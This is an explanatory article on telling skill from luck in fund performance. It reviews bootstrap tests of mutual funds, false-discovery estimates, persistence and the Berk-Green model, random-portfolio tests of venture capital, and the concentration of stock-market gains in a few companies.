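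To test a whole population of funds, researchers compare real funds with simulated funds of the same rank. For example, they compare the best real fund with the best fund in each simulation, and the real fund at the top 5% mark with the fund at that mark in each simulation. They mostly rank funds by t-statistic, because small, risky or short-lived funds would otherwise fill the top and bottom places.

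The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can't account for a loss that is missing from the record. Step 2 turns a clean ten-year record from the nineteen-in-twenty strategy into ten zeros, and resampling those zeros can never produce a gain. The test would therefore treat the record as certain proof of skill, even though the strategy has no alpha.

### More stars than luck predicts

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) applied the bootstrap to American share funds from 1975 to 2002. Their paper, *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, was published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2006. They mainly used the 1,788 funds with at least 60 months of returns. Their benchmark, the four-factor model, adjusts for the market, company size, how cheap the shares are and recent price rises. All returns are after fees and trading costs.

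| Estimated alpha | Funds expected by luck | Actual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% a year | 9 | 29 |
| Below −6% a year | 63 | 128 |

Both extremes contained more funds than luck alone would have produced. The typical fund still did badly, with an alpha of about −1.2% a year. Kosowski and colleagues judged that about half of the funds with an estimated alpha above 7% a year had skilled managers and the other half were lucky. Even an investor who knew this could not have told the skilled managers from the lucky ones.

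The skill was mostly in growth funds, which buy companies with fast-rising profits. Among funds that aim for income, the best records were no better than luck would produce. Ordinary tests wrongly classed the top tenth of the income funds as significant because they did not account for the fact that some funds must come top even if none has skill.

The 29 funds are overwhelming evidence of skill only if each fund has its own luck. In that case, a count that averages nine would normally vary by only about three. In their main test, Kosowski and colleagues drew each fund's months separately, so a good month for one simulated fund was unrelated to a good month for another. Real funds, however, often own the same shares. Suppose 100 funds without skill all make the same bet, which has a 5% chance of an outstanding result. On average, five of them will have outstanding records, just as if they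 had made separate bets. But there is a 5% chance that all 100 will, whereas with separate bets even 20 would be almost impossible.

Kosowski and colleagues also ran versions that allowed for links between funds, and reported similar results.

### Drawing the same months for every fund

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, ran 10,000 simulations using the returns of 3,156 American share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. Each simulation drew calendar months at random and used the returns of all the funds and the benchmark from those months, which preserved the correlations between funds. White's Reality Check resamples the returns of trading strategies in much the same way.

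The next table gives their t-statistics at several ranks, measured against a three-factor benchmark (market, size and cheapness). Returns before fees already have trading costs deducted. The percentages in brackets show how often luck alone produced a lower figure at the same rank, so a value near 100% suggests skill and one near zero suggests a lack of it.

| Rank of fund | Luck alone, on average | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
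|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% mark | −1.71 | −2.84 (0.1%) | −2.19 (4%) |
| Middle | −0.01 | −0.62 (0.04%) | −0.06 (39%) |
| Top 10% mark | 1.30 | 1.01 (8%) | 1.59 (90%) |
| Top 5% mark | 1.68 | 1.54 (31%) | 2.04 (92%) |
| Top 1% mark | 2.45 | 2.47 (57%) | 3.03 (97%) |

After fees, most funds did worse than luck would predict if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Only the top 3% or so did about as well as predicted, and even they fell short once the benchmark also accounted for recent price rises. Before fees, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck alone would predict. Some managers therefore seem to pick shares well and others badly, but investors get little of the benefit.

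Fama and French then reran their test on the period Kosowski and colleagues had used, and the results show where the disagreement comes from. The table gives the top 5% mark, after fees and measured against the four-factor benchmark.

| Test | How often luck gave a lower figure |
|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues, 1975–2002 | More than 99% |
| Same period and rules for including funds, but whole months drawn | 82% |
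| Same period, with Fama and French's rules for including funds | 68% |
| Fama and French's own period, 1984–2006 | 24% |

Drawing whole months removed much of the apparent certainty. Requiring 60 months of returns had also favored a finding of skill, since funds that last five years tend to be those that did well. But the choice of years made the largest difference. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may once have been a larger share of the industry and later left for better-paid work, such as at hedge funds. They also note that the older data have more errors. Kosowski and colleagues had likewise found fewer skilled managers after 1990.

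### How skill can hide in a crowd

The comparison with luck can miss real skill when most funds have negative alphas. Suppose 10% of funds are skilled and have t-statistics centred on +1, while the other 90% don't cover their fees and have t-statistics centred on −1. The cutoff for the top 5% of funds would then be 1.27, well below the 1.64 that luck would produce if all true alphas were zero. The cutoff for the top 1% would be 2.30, almost the same as luck's 2.33. These results look much like Fama and French's figures after fees.

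Fama and French acknowledge that good funds may be mixed in with bad ones that were lucky. They estimated how much true alphas differ by giving each simulated fund a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then looking for the spread that best reproduced the actual results before fees. Across all funds, a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year fitted best. For large funds, the estimate from the best records was only 0.75 points.

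The average fund charged about 1.3 points a year in fees. If true alphas before fees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25, about 15% of funds have enough skill to cover a fee of that size. On average, those funds would beat the benchmark by about 0.65 points a year after fees. That is more hopeful than "few funds cover their costs", but it depends on the assumed bell curve. The advantage is also small compared with the effect of luck, since the typical standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4 points.

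An investor can use these figures to estimate how far to discount a good record. Variation in true alpha accounts for only 12% of the variation in estimated alphas, because 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) is 0.12. A typical fund that beat its benchmark by five points a year before fees therefore has an expected true alpha of about 0.6 points, which is less than half the average fee. Its estimated alpha would have to be nearly 11 points for its expected true alpha to cover that fee. The required estimate is lower for a fund with a longer or steadier record, because its standard error is smaller.

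### Errors in both tests

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, checked whether each bootstrap reached the right answer on data where they knew which funds had skill. They made the data from the returns of real funds, either setting all the alphas to zero or giving some funds a known amount of skill.

The method of Kosowski and colleagues detected skill far too often when no fund had any. In data for 1984 to 1988, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 8.5% to 23% of the time, depending on which rank it examined. With funds from the full 1984 to 2018 period, the false alarm rate reached about 40% in tests designed for a rate of 10%.

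Fama and French's method had the opposite fault. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75, which is excellent, the test detected that skill at most 15% of the time. The cause was funds with short histories. When the simulation draws months from the whole period, a fund with a 23-month history might end up with anywhere from 11 to 42 months of returns. If it gets only a few, its t-statistic can be enormous by chance. These chance results make the test overstate what luck can produce, so the skilled funds don't stand out.

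Funds drawn too often don't offset those drawn too rarely, because going from 23 months to 35 changes the distribution of t-statistics very little, while going from 23 to 11 makes extreme values much more common. Fama and French had considered this problem and argued that the two effects would roughly offset each other. They expected any remaining error to make skill slightly too easy to find.

Harvey and Liu suggest two fixes. The first still draws whole months but includes only funds with at least 60 months of returns. That excludes 1,163 of their 4,007 funds, many of which closed early, so it brings back some survivorship bias. The second keeps every fund with at least 12 months of returns and discards implausible t-statistics from each simulation, about 15 out of 2,876. With these fixes, the evidence for skill falls between what the two earlier studies found.

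No repair makes the test good at detecting skill. In the 1984–88 data, using only funds with full histories raised the best detection rate from 15% to only 22%. The best of the truly skilled funds had an average t-statistic of 2.94, compared with 2.65 for the best of the unskilled funds, and the highest estimated alpha was larger among the unskilled funds. Even when a tenth of the funds had an information ratio of 1, the test missed them a third of the time.

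That seems to contradict Fama and French, who argue that 3,156 funds give their method plenty of power. But Fama and French were measuring how widely true alphas vary across all funds, which affects both ends of the ranking, while Harvey and Liu were looking for a small group of winners in an otherwise unskilled population. A large sample helps much more with measuring that variation than with finding a few winners.

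The benchmark can also cause errors. Zhang and Yan (2017), in *A skeptical appraisal of the bootstrap approach in fund performance evaluation*, simulated 2,000 funds with 273 months of returns each and found that the bootstrap could falsely indicate skill among the top funds even when every true alpha was zero. Omitting a factor from the benchmark was especially harmful, and could make good managers look bad or bad ones look good. Resampling whole months helped but did not remove the problem.

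### The same test on British funds

Kosowski and colleagues studied different years from Fama and French and used different rules for including funds. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, removed these differences by running both bootstraps on the same British data. Their sample had 561 funds investing in British shares between January 1998 and September 2008.

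Among British funds, the actual t-statistic at the top 1% mark was 3.08 before management fees. When each fund's months were drawn separately, luck produced values between 1.77 and 3.06 in 90% of simulations, so the actual value was just above the range. When whole months were drawn for all funds together, the range was 1.43 to 3.36, which included the actual value. The best managers therefore looked skilled under the first method but not under the second.

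After fees, the actual funds did no better at any rank than the range that luck would produce under either method. Blake and colleagues repeated the test with a measure that includes market timing, the ability to hold more shares before the market rises and fewer before it falls. The average fund showed no significant skill on that measure either.

For an investor who pays the fees, the results for British funds support the same conclusion as those for American funds. They are weaker evidence about whether managers can pick shares, because ten years is a short time and a good deal of skill would go undetected within the wider range.

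### Counting the lucky funds

The bootstrap shows whether any skill exists, but investors also want to know how many managers have it. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated this by counting the funds that passed an ordinary test and subtracting those that passed by luck. They call a fund skilled if its true alpha after fees is positive, unskilled if it is negative, and zero-alpha if the manager earns just enough to cover the fees.

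In their illustration, 75% of funds are zero-alpha, 23% are unskilled and 2% are skilled. The skilled funds have t-statistics centred on 3. If the test requires a t-statistic above 1.65, about 5.6% of all funds pass. A zero-alpha fund has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so lucky funds make up 0.05 × 75%, or 3.75%, of the population. Subtracting these from the 5.6% leaves about 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The remaining 0.2% are skilled funds that failed the test through bad luck.

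The calculation requires the share of zero-alpha funds, which nobody can observe, so it is estimated from the funds with unremarkable results. When a fund's true alpha is zero, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 40% of zero-alpha funds should have p-values above 0.6. Funds with large positive or negative alphas will rarely have p-values that high. In the illustration, the t-statistics of unskilled funds are centred on −2.5, and about 30.5% of all funds have p-values above 0.6. Dividing that 30.5% by 0.4 gives an estimated zero-alpha share of 76%, compared with the true share of 75%.

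Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American share funds between 1975 and 2006.

| Type of fund | After fees | Before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| Zero-alpha | 75.4% | 85.9% |
| Unskilled | 24.0% | 4.5% |

The 0.6% is too small to distinguish from zero. Before fees, nearly one manager in ten was good enough to beat the benchmark, but fees took almost all of the gain. Fees also explain most of the failures, since few managers were bad enough to lose to the benchmark before fees.

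The estimated share of skilled funds was much higher in early 1990, at 14.4%, and fell as the number of funds grew. When Barras and colleagues treated each five-year period of a fund's life as a separate fund, they estimated that 2.4% were skilled, which suggests that a few managers do well for a while.

### Are most funds really at zero?

The method works well in the illustration because skilled and unskilled funds are far from average, but real differences may be smaller. Suppose only half of all funds are zero-alpha, a quarter have a true alpha of two points a year and a quarter have minus two. If the standard error is also two points, the t-statistics of the skilled and unskilled funds are centred on +1 and −1, and many of these funds will have unremarkable results. About 33% of all funds will then have p-values above 0.6, so the method estimates that 82% are zero-alpha, wrongly counting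 63% of the skilled and unskilled funds in that group.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found nearly the same failure rate in simulations based on real funds. The test misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus two points as zero-alpha. Two points is a large alpha, more than the average fee. They concluded that the test's low power casts doubt on its use for judging funds.

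In a reply, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) reproduced these results but argued that the bias is much smaller under other reasonable assumptions. They also found that the method performed far better with data extended to 2018, which is plausible because longer records have smaller standard errors.

Longer records help only with funds that last, and the objection still applies to the original estimate. The 75.4% is best read as the share of funds whose alphas are too small for the data to distinguish from zero. That reading is compatible with Fama and French's estimate that true alphas before fees vary by about 1.25 points, which would put most funds within a point or two of zero after fees.

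*Mutual funds conditional performance free of data snooping bias* describes a version of the method that uses fund characteristics to try to raise its power. In simulations, this version found more of the funds with truly positive alphas than earlier methods did, provided that the chosen characteristic was related to skill.

### Do winners keep winning?

An older approach is to pick the funds that did best in one period and check how they do in the next. Their good results should carry over if they came from skill, but not if they came from luck. Economists call this carry-over "performance persistence".

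The best-known study, Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), sorted American share funds into tenths by their return in the previous year, using data from 1962 to 1993. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about eight percentage points over the following year. This gap is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because more than half of it came from the size of the companies the funds held and recent rises in their share prices. The winners happened to own shares that had gone up, and such shares tend to keep rising for a while. Differences in fees and trading costs explained another part of the gap. Most of the rest came from the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

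Kosowski and colleagues repeated this kind of test, ranking funds by past alpha and using the bootstrap. They found that the top tenth continued to beat the benchmark after fees. Barras and colleagues simulated a strategy that bought funds with very high t-statistics and became more selective in years when they estimated that more of the winners were lucky. The strategy had an alpha of 1.45% a year between 1980 and 2006. Both results include the early years, when skill seems to have been more common. Fama and French reported that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992, according to the summary of a 2009 version of their study that Evidence Investor reproduces.

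The latest S&P persistence scorecard, for the end of 2025, can't show whether funds have skill, because even real skill would hardly change its results. If true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, as Fama and French estimated, and luck has a standard deviation of six points a year, skill would raise the expected share of large-company funds that stay in the top half for four more years from 6% to 8%, and for two more years from 25% to 27%. The actual shares were 4% over four years and 49% over two, so swings that raised or lowered many funds' returns at once probably mattered far more than this amount of skill.

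Fama and French make a related criticism of persistence tests. When researchers rank funds by performance over a short period, the ranking mostly reflects luck, so the winners include few skilled managers and have little lasting advantage as a group. Fama and French prefer to test each fund's whole record because a longer history contains more information.

### How new money can erase a skilled manager's alpha

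Even a perfect persistence test might miss skill. In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green published a model in which managers differ in skill but no fund is expected to beat its benchmark after fees. As Fama and French outline it, a manager has a permanent ability to find good investments, but the costs of using it grow with the size of the fund. A large fund moves prices when it trades and has to put some of its money into weaker ideas. Investors watch returns and send money to managers who seem skilled, until the fund is so large that its expected alpha after fees is zero.

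A simple version makes the costs rise in proportion to size:

alpha before fees = edge on the first dollar − cost per billion × size in billions

Suppose each extra billion dollars lowers a fund's alpha by 0.5 percentage points and every fund charges 1%. A manager with an edge of 2% will attract money until the fund reaches $2 billion. At that size, alpha is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1%, which just covers the fee. A manager with an edge of 4% will attract money until the fund reaches $6 billion.

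| Manager | Edge on the first dollar | Size of fund | Alpha before fees | Alpha after fees | Value added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | $2 billion | 1% | 0 | $20 million |
| Excellent | 4% | $6 billion | 1% | 0 | $60 million |
| Unskilled, but mistaken for good | 0 | $2 billion | −1% | −2% | −$20 million |

The good manager and the excellent one have identical alphas. Neither will show persistence after fees, although both are skilled. Their skill appears in the last column, which shows alpha before fees multiplied by fund size. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen proposed this measure, value added, in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015). It is the money a manager takes from financial markets in a year. They estimated that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences in value added between funds lasted as long as ten years.

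In an earlier, similar calculation, Kosowski and colleagues estimated that skilled funds together added about $1.2 billion a year after all costs, while the worst funds destroyed about $1.5 billion.

Berk and Green's argument is a serious objection to treating a lack of persistence as proof of luck. Barras and colleagues found that 18% of the funds with the largest inflows had been skilled over the previous five years, but only 2.4% were over the next five, which they regard as broadly consistent with Berk and Green. But a group that investors chose for its high returns would show the same drop if most of its members had merely been lucky. The correction for luck doesn't solve this, because it assumes that p-values among zero-alpha funds are spread evenly, and they aren't in a group picked for its success.

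### Telling skill from luck when money moves

The average fund's alpha after fees can help separate the two explanations. It should be about zero if Berk and Green are right, and negative by at least the amount of the fees if managers have no skill. Fama and French combined all the funds in their sample, weighting them by size, and found an alpha after fees between −0.8% and −1.1% a year, with t-statistics of −2.5 to −3. Before fees, it was close to zero. For the average dollar invested, the results therefore look like what managers without skill would produce after fees. But some investors may be slow to leave bad funds or may not notice what they pay, in which case Berk and Green's model could still describe the better funds.

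The model also predicts that large funds will have less extreme records, both good and bad, because growth reduces the returns of the best funds and investors leave the worst. Fama and French found that the largest funds had fewer outstanding records than small funds, as predicted, but their worst records were at least as bad.

Fama and French also object on theoretical grounds that active investors as a group own roughly the whole market, so before costs their gains and losses relative to it must cancel out. This means active investors can't all have positive alphas, though mutual funds could, but only if investors outside the industry lost the same amount.

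Measuring skill in dollars doesn't remove the effect of luck. Suppose luck makes the excellent manager's results vary by six percentage points a year. On $6 billion, that is $360 million a year, six times the true value added of $60 million. After ten years, the standard error of the average is still $114 million a year, so the t-statistic is about 0.5, the same as dividing an alpha of 1% by its standard error of 1.9%.

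Testing managers as a group gives clearer results than testing them individually. Researchers can rank managers by their value added in one period and measure the group in a later one, which removes the luck that got them selected. If 100 excellent managers had independent luck, the standard error of their average over ten years would fall to about $11 million, so value added of $60 million would be easy to detect. Lucky managers with funds of the same size would average below zero, because they would pay the costs of a large fund without an edge. Shared bets would make the test less precise, so a fair benchmark and more than one market period are essential.

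Another test would use funds that stop taking new money. Closing a fund should protect what is left of a skilled manager's alpha if growth had been reducing it, but should make no difference if the record was luck. The Schroder Ultra Fund closed to new investors in 1998 and returned 107% a year over the three years to 2001, the highest of about 6,000 funds, according to Kosowski and colleagues. That fits the skill explanation, but it is only one case, and it is famous because it finished first. The Medallion fund, which limited its size and paid out most of its profits, also fits. A proper test would follow every fund that closed to new investors, including those whose returns then fell.

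Even if such tests found plenty of skill, ordinary investors might not gain from it. In Berk and Green's model, investors earn exactly the same return whether they pick the excellent manager or the good one, because other people's money has already made the excellent manager's fund too large. Fama and French take the opposite view of the evidence but reach a similar practical conclusion, as they expect low-cost index funds to do about as well in future as the top 3% of past winners, and better than the rest.

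## Venture capital, where a few winners make most of the profit

Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy people to buy stakes in young private companies. A firm usually runs a series of funds, each lasting about ten years. Venture capital payoffs have positive skew. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) cites American research that found average gains of more than 400% on companies that went public and 143% on those sold to another company. The most common outcome was a write-off, which lost nearly all the money invested.

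### One company can make the fund

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups and gets its money back after ten years.

| Number of companies | Each returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Nothing | 0 |
| 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $45 million |
| 1 | $150 million | $150 million |
| All 20 | | $220 million |

The fund returns 2.2 times its capital, or 8.2% a year. If its best company had failed too, and its other 19 investments had performed the same, the fund would have returned 0.7 times its capital, a loss of 3.5% a year.

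Suppose one start-up in 50 is a winner of that size. A manager who picks 20 at random has a 33% chance of owning at least one, and a skilled manager who finds them twice as often has a 56% chance. If a tenth of managers have that skill, they run only 16% of the funds with a big winner. Over 20 such funds, the random picker would average eight big winners and the skilled manager 16. The skilled manager would still have only about a 70% chance of passing a test that random pickers pass at most 5% of the time.

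### Comparing investors with random portfolios

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) tests whether real portfolios do better than random ones. It uses data on start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022 from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. The sample has 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups, though the start-up figure apparently counts a company once for each funding stage it reached.

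The database doesn't give valuations, so the researchers measured success by the size of funding rounds. A start-up that raises $4 million and then $10 million has a multiple of 2.5. One that raises no further money within three years has a multiple of zero. An investor's score is the average multiple of the companies in their portfolio. The average start-up had a multiple of 1.78, and the average investor scored 1.47. About 18% of portfolios scored zero.

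These multiples are not returns, because the start-up's multiple of 2.5 could mean either a gain or a loss for its earlier investors. If it sold a 20% stake in each round, its value rose from $20 million to $50 million. If it sold 20% in the first round and 40% in the second, it was worth only $25 million afterwards, including the $10 million of new cash, and its earlier investors had lost money.

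For each real investment, the researchers drew a random one from the same year, industry and region. An investor with six deals in European health companies in 2016 would get six random deals of that kind. The researchers repeated the draw 1,000 times for every investor.

The real and random portfolios had very similar results. Real portfolios scored five or more no more often than random ones. They scored zero about two percentage points less often, and a statistical test detected a difference only in the lower part of the distribution. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because a company may stop raising money when it becomes profitable as well as when it fails.

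### Ranking the best investors against the luckiest

Since even random portfolios produce some spectacular results, Knicker and colleagues also compared each investor with the random portfolio of the same rank. For the investor ranked k out of N, the probability of a score M under random selection is proportional to

S(M)^(k − 1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N − k)

Here S(M) is the chance that a random portfolio scores above M, F(M) is the chance that it scores below, and ρ(M) is the probability density at M. The formula combines the chances that k − 1 portfolios do better, one scores exactly M and the rest do worse. The researchers then measured how many standard deviations each real investor's score was from the average for that rank.

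Most were within two standard deviations. The worst investors did about as well as the worst random portfolios, and the best did somewhat worse than the best random ones. The study found a similar pattern among 2,810 analysts who forecast company earnings. Reassigning their errors at random hardly changed the distribution of accuracy, and the top analysts were slightly less accurate than the luckiest random ones.

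The result for the best investor is weaker evidence than it seems. With fat tails, a few enormous scores pull up the average for first place. If portfolio scores had a tail exponent of 1.5, the best of several thousand random portfolios would fall below that average about 80% of the time. The rank formula also assumes that investors' luck is independent, but many of them back the same companies.

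A more serious limit is that the random portfolios contain only companies that venture capitalists had already chosen. By construction, the real and random portfolios have the same average score, so the test can't show whether venture capitalists as a group choose well.

It can also miss large differences between managers. In the earlier example, a tenth of managers find big winners twice as often as the rest. Real funds would then own at least one big winner 35.5% of the time, almost the same as the 35.9% for random portfolios drawn from the same deals. For two or more big winners, the figures are 7.3% and 7.1%.

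Knicker and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that individual managers lack skill. The data don't include how much each investor put into each company, so they can't show whether some put more money into their winners. But the study shows that a top ranking in venture capital is poor evidence of skill, because random selection would produce equally good results at the top.

### Do good funds follow good funds?

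A manager's next fund provides new evidence. The main evidence for skill in *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) is that firms whose funds did well tended to do well again. Nanda and colleagues quote that study's correlations between the returns of one venture capital fund and the firm's next as 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the measure. Mutual funds show much less persistence.

Part of this correlation arises because firms usually raise a new fund before the previous one has finished. Two venture funds from the same firm overlap by an average of 5.8 years, so a boom in internet companies, for example, can lift both. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, separated this effect from lasting differences between firms. They used the returns after fees of 842 venture funds run by 409 firms, all started by 2001. In their model,

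ten-year return = average + 10 × lasting difference + shocks shared by overlapping funds + luck specific to the fund

The returns are in logarithms, which turns compounding into addition. If funds from the same firm have similar returns even when they don't overlap in time, the similarity must come from the lasting difference between firms. Any extra similarity that grows with the overlap comes from the shared shocks.

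| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between firms | 0.243 | 3.5% |
| Shocks shared by overlapping funds | 0.675 | 9.7% |
| Luck specific to the fund | 6.015 | 86.8% |

When two funds from the same firm overlap by the average amount, shared shocks account for 62% of the resemblance between them. But the lasting differences between firms are large. A firm at the 75th percentile has an expected return 6.6 percentage points a year higher than a firm at the 25th percentile.

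The better firms are hard to identify. Among venture firms with five past funds and an average return in the top quarter, only 37% truly belong there, compared with 25% by chance. Even after 50 funds, far more than any firm has run, the share would be only 53%. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that investors would need a record of at least 25 funds per firm to identify the best firms with reasonable certainty, but the median firm in their sample had one.

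These estimates help reconcile the evidence for persistence with the random-portfolio study. If lasting differences between firms account for 3.5% of the variance, removing them would narrow the spread of results by less than 2%. The distribution would look almost the same without any skill, even though choosing a better firm would add several percentage points to an investor's annual return.

Investors also have to commit money before they know how the previous fund will end. In *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the results available when each firm was raising its next fund. Persistence remained among venture funds but largely disappeared among buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies. Venture records are therefore more useful to investors than buyout records, but a firm's two funds could still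 have benefited from the same boom. Korteweg and Sørensen found that lasting differences between firms shrank after 2000, especially in venture capital.

### How early luck can bring better deals

Even a lasting difference need not have started with skill. Anyone with enough money can buy a listed share, but a start-up's founders can choose their investors. They often prefer well-known firms and may accept a lower price from them. A firm that was lucky early on could therefore get better deals later.

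Nanda and colleagues tested this idea with American venture investments made between 1961 and 2008, following the companies until 2016. For each extra company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher, from a base of nearly 20%. The advantage faded by about the 60th investment, which a typical firm makes in its third or fourth fund.

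About half of this persistence came from where and when firms invested. To test whether the rest came from an ability to pick or advise companies, the researchers replaced each firm's early successes with those of other investors' companies in the same year, state, industry and funding stage. The firm had neither picked nor advised those companies, yet their success predicted its later results about as well as its own early success did. This suggests that the early success came mostly from investing in the right markets at the right time.

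When successful firms moved into industries or regions that were new to them, they were no better than other firms at choosing markets. This is some evidence against the idea that their success came from skill in choosing the right market.

After early success, venture firms invested alone less often, joined larger groups of investors and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained among firms investing in the same kinds of companies.

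The evidence for better access is indirect, because the database doesn't record which investors a start-up turned down. Counting companies that go public also ignores how much each one made for its investors. As with Taleb's binary bets, a company that doubles an investor's money counts the same as one that multiplies it by 100. A firm could be skilled at finding the few very large winners, or at putting more money into them, without having a higher success rate.

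If early luck does bring better deals, a firm whose early record was luck then has a positive true alpha, at least before fees. An investor choosing a fund today mainly needs to know whether the firm still gets those better deals. Nanda and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of the persistence in performance comes from individual partners, so a record may be worth much less after the partners who built it leave.

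### A milder form in listed shares

Returns from listed companies also depend on a few big winners. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculated how much more shareholders gained from each American company than they would have earned on Treasury bills.

| Period | Companies | Net gain above bills | Companies that account for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | 25,383 | $43 trillion | 89 |
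| 2017–2025 | 7,820 | $48 trillion | 13 |
| 1926–2025 | 29,081 | $91 trillion | 46 |

Over the full century, 1,082 US companies, or 3.7% of the total, account for the entire net gain. Another 10,802 companies also beat Treasury bills, but their gains only offset the $10.7 trillion that the remaining 59% lost relative to bills. Before those losses are subtracted, the top 3.7% account for about 90% of the gains. *Long-Term Shareholder Returns* (Bessembinder, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern worldwide, with 2.4% of companies accounting for the whole net gain from 1990 to 2020.

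Compounding would produce some of this concentration even if every company had the same prospects. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) illustrates this with a share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% in each period. After two periods, it has a 25% chance of being up 44%, a 50% chance of being down 4% and a 25% chance of being down 36%. The average return is zero, but three-quarters of such shares lose money.

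### Why a random small portfolio usually trails the index

The same lopsidedness affects anyone who owns shares in only a few companies. Suppose a market has 100 companies of equal size. Over ten years, 99 of them gain 50% and one gains 5,000%, so an index of all 100 roughly doubles. A random portfolio of 25 companies has a one-in-four chance of including the winner.

| Random portfolio of 25 | Chance | Return over ten years |
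|---|---|---|
| Includes the winner | 25% | +248% |
| Misses the winner | 75% | +50% |
| Average | | +99.5% |

On average, these portfolios exactly match the index, but three out of four trail it, even though their managers have made no mistakes and charged no fees.

In the 2018 study, Bessembinder measured this effect in real share prices by drawing random portfolios, weighted by company size, every month from 1926 to 2016. Portfolios of 25 shares beat the market in 48.7% of single years, 45.4% of decades and 36.8% of full 90-year histories. Of the portfolios that held one random share each month, only 4% beat the market over the 90 years.

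A manager who trails the index may therefore have an expected return as good as the market's. Over a single year, though, the effect is small. In an average year, 36% of large-company American funds beat the S&P 500, which is 14 points short of an even chance. If those funds are as concentrated as Bessembinder's 25-share portfolios, missing the winners explains little more than one point of that gap.
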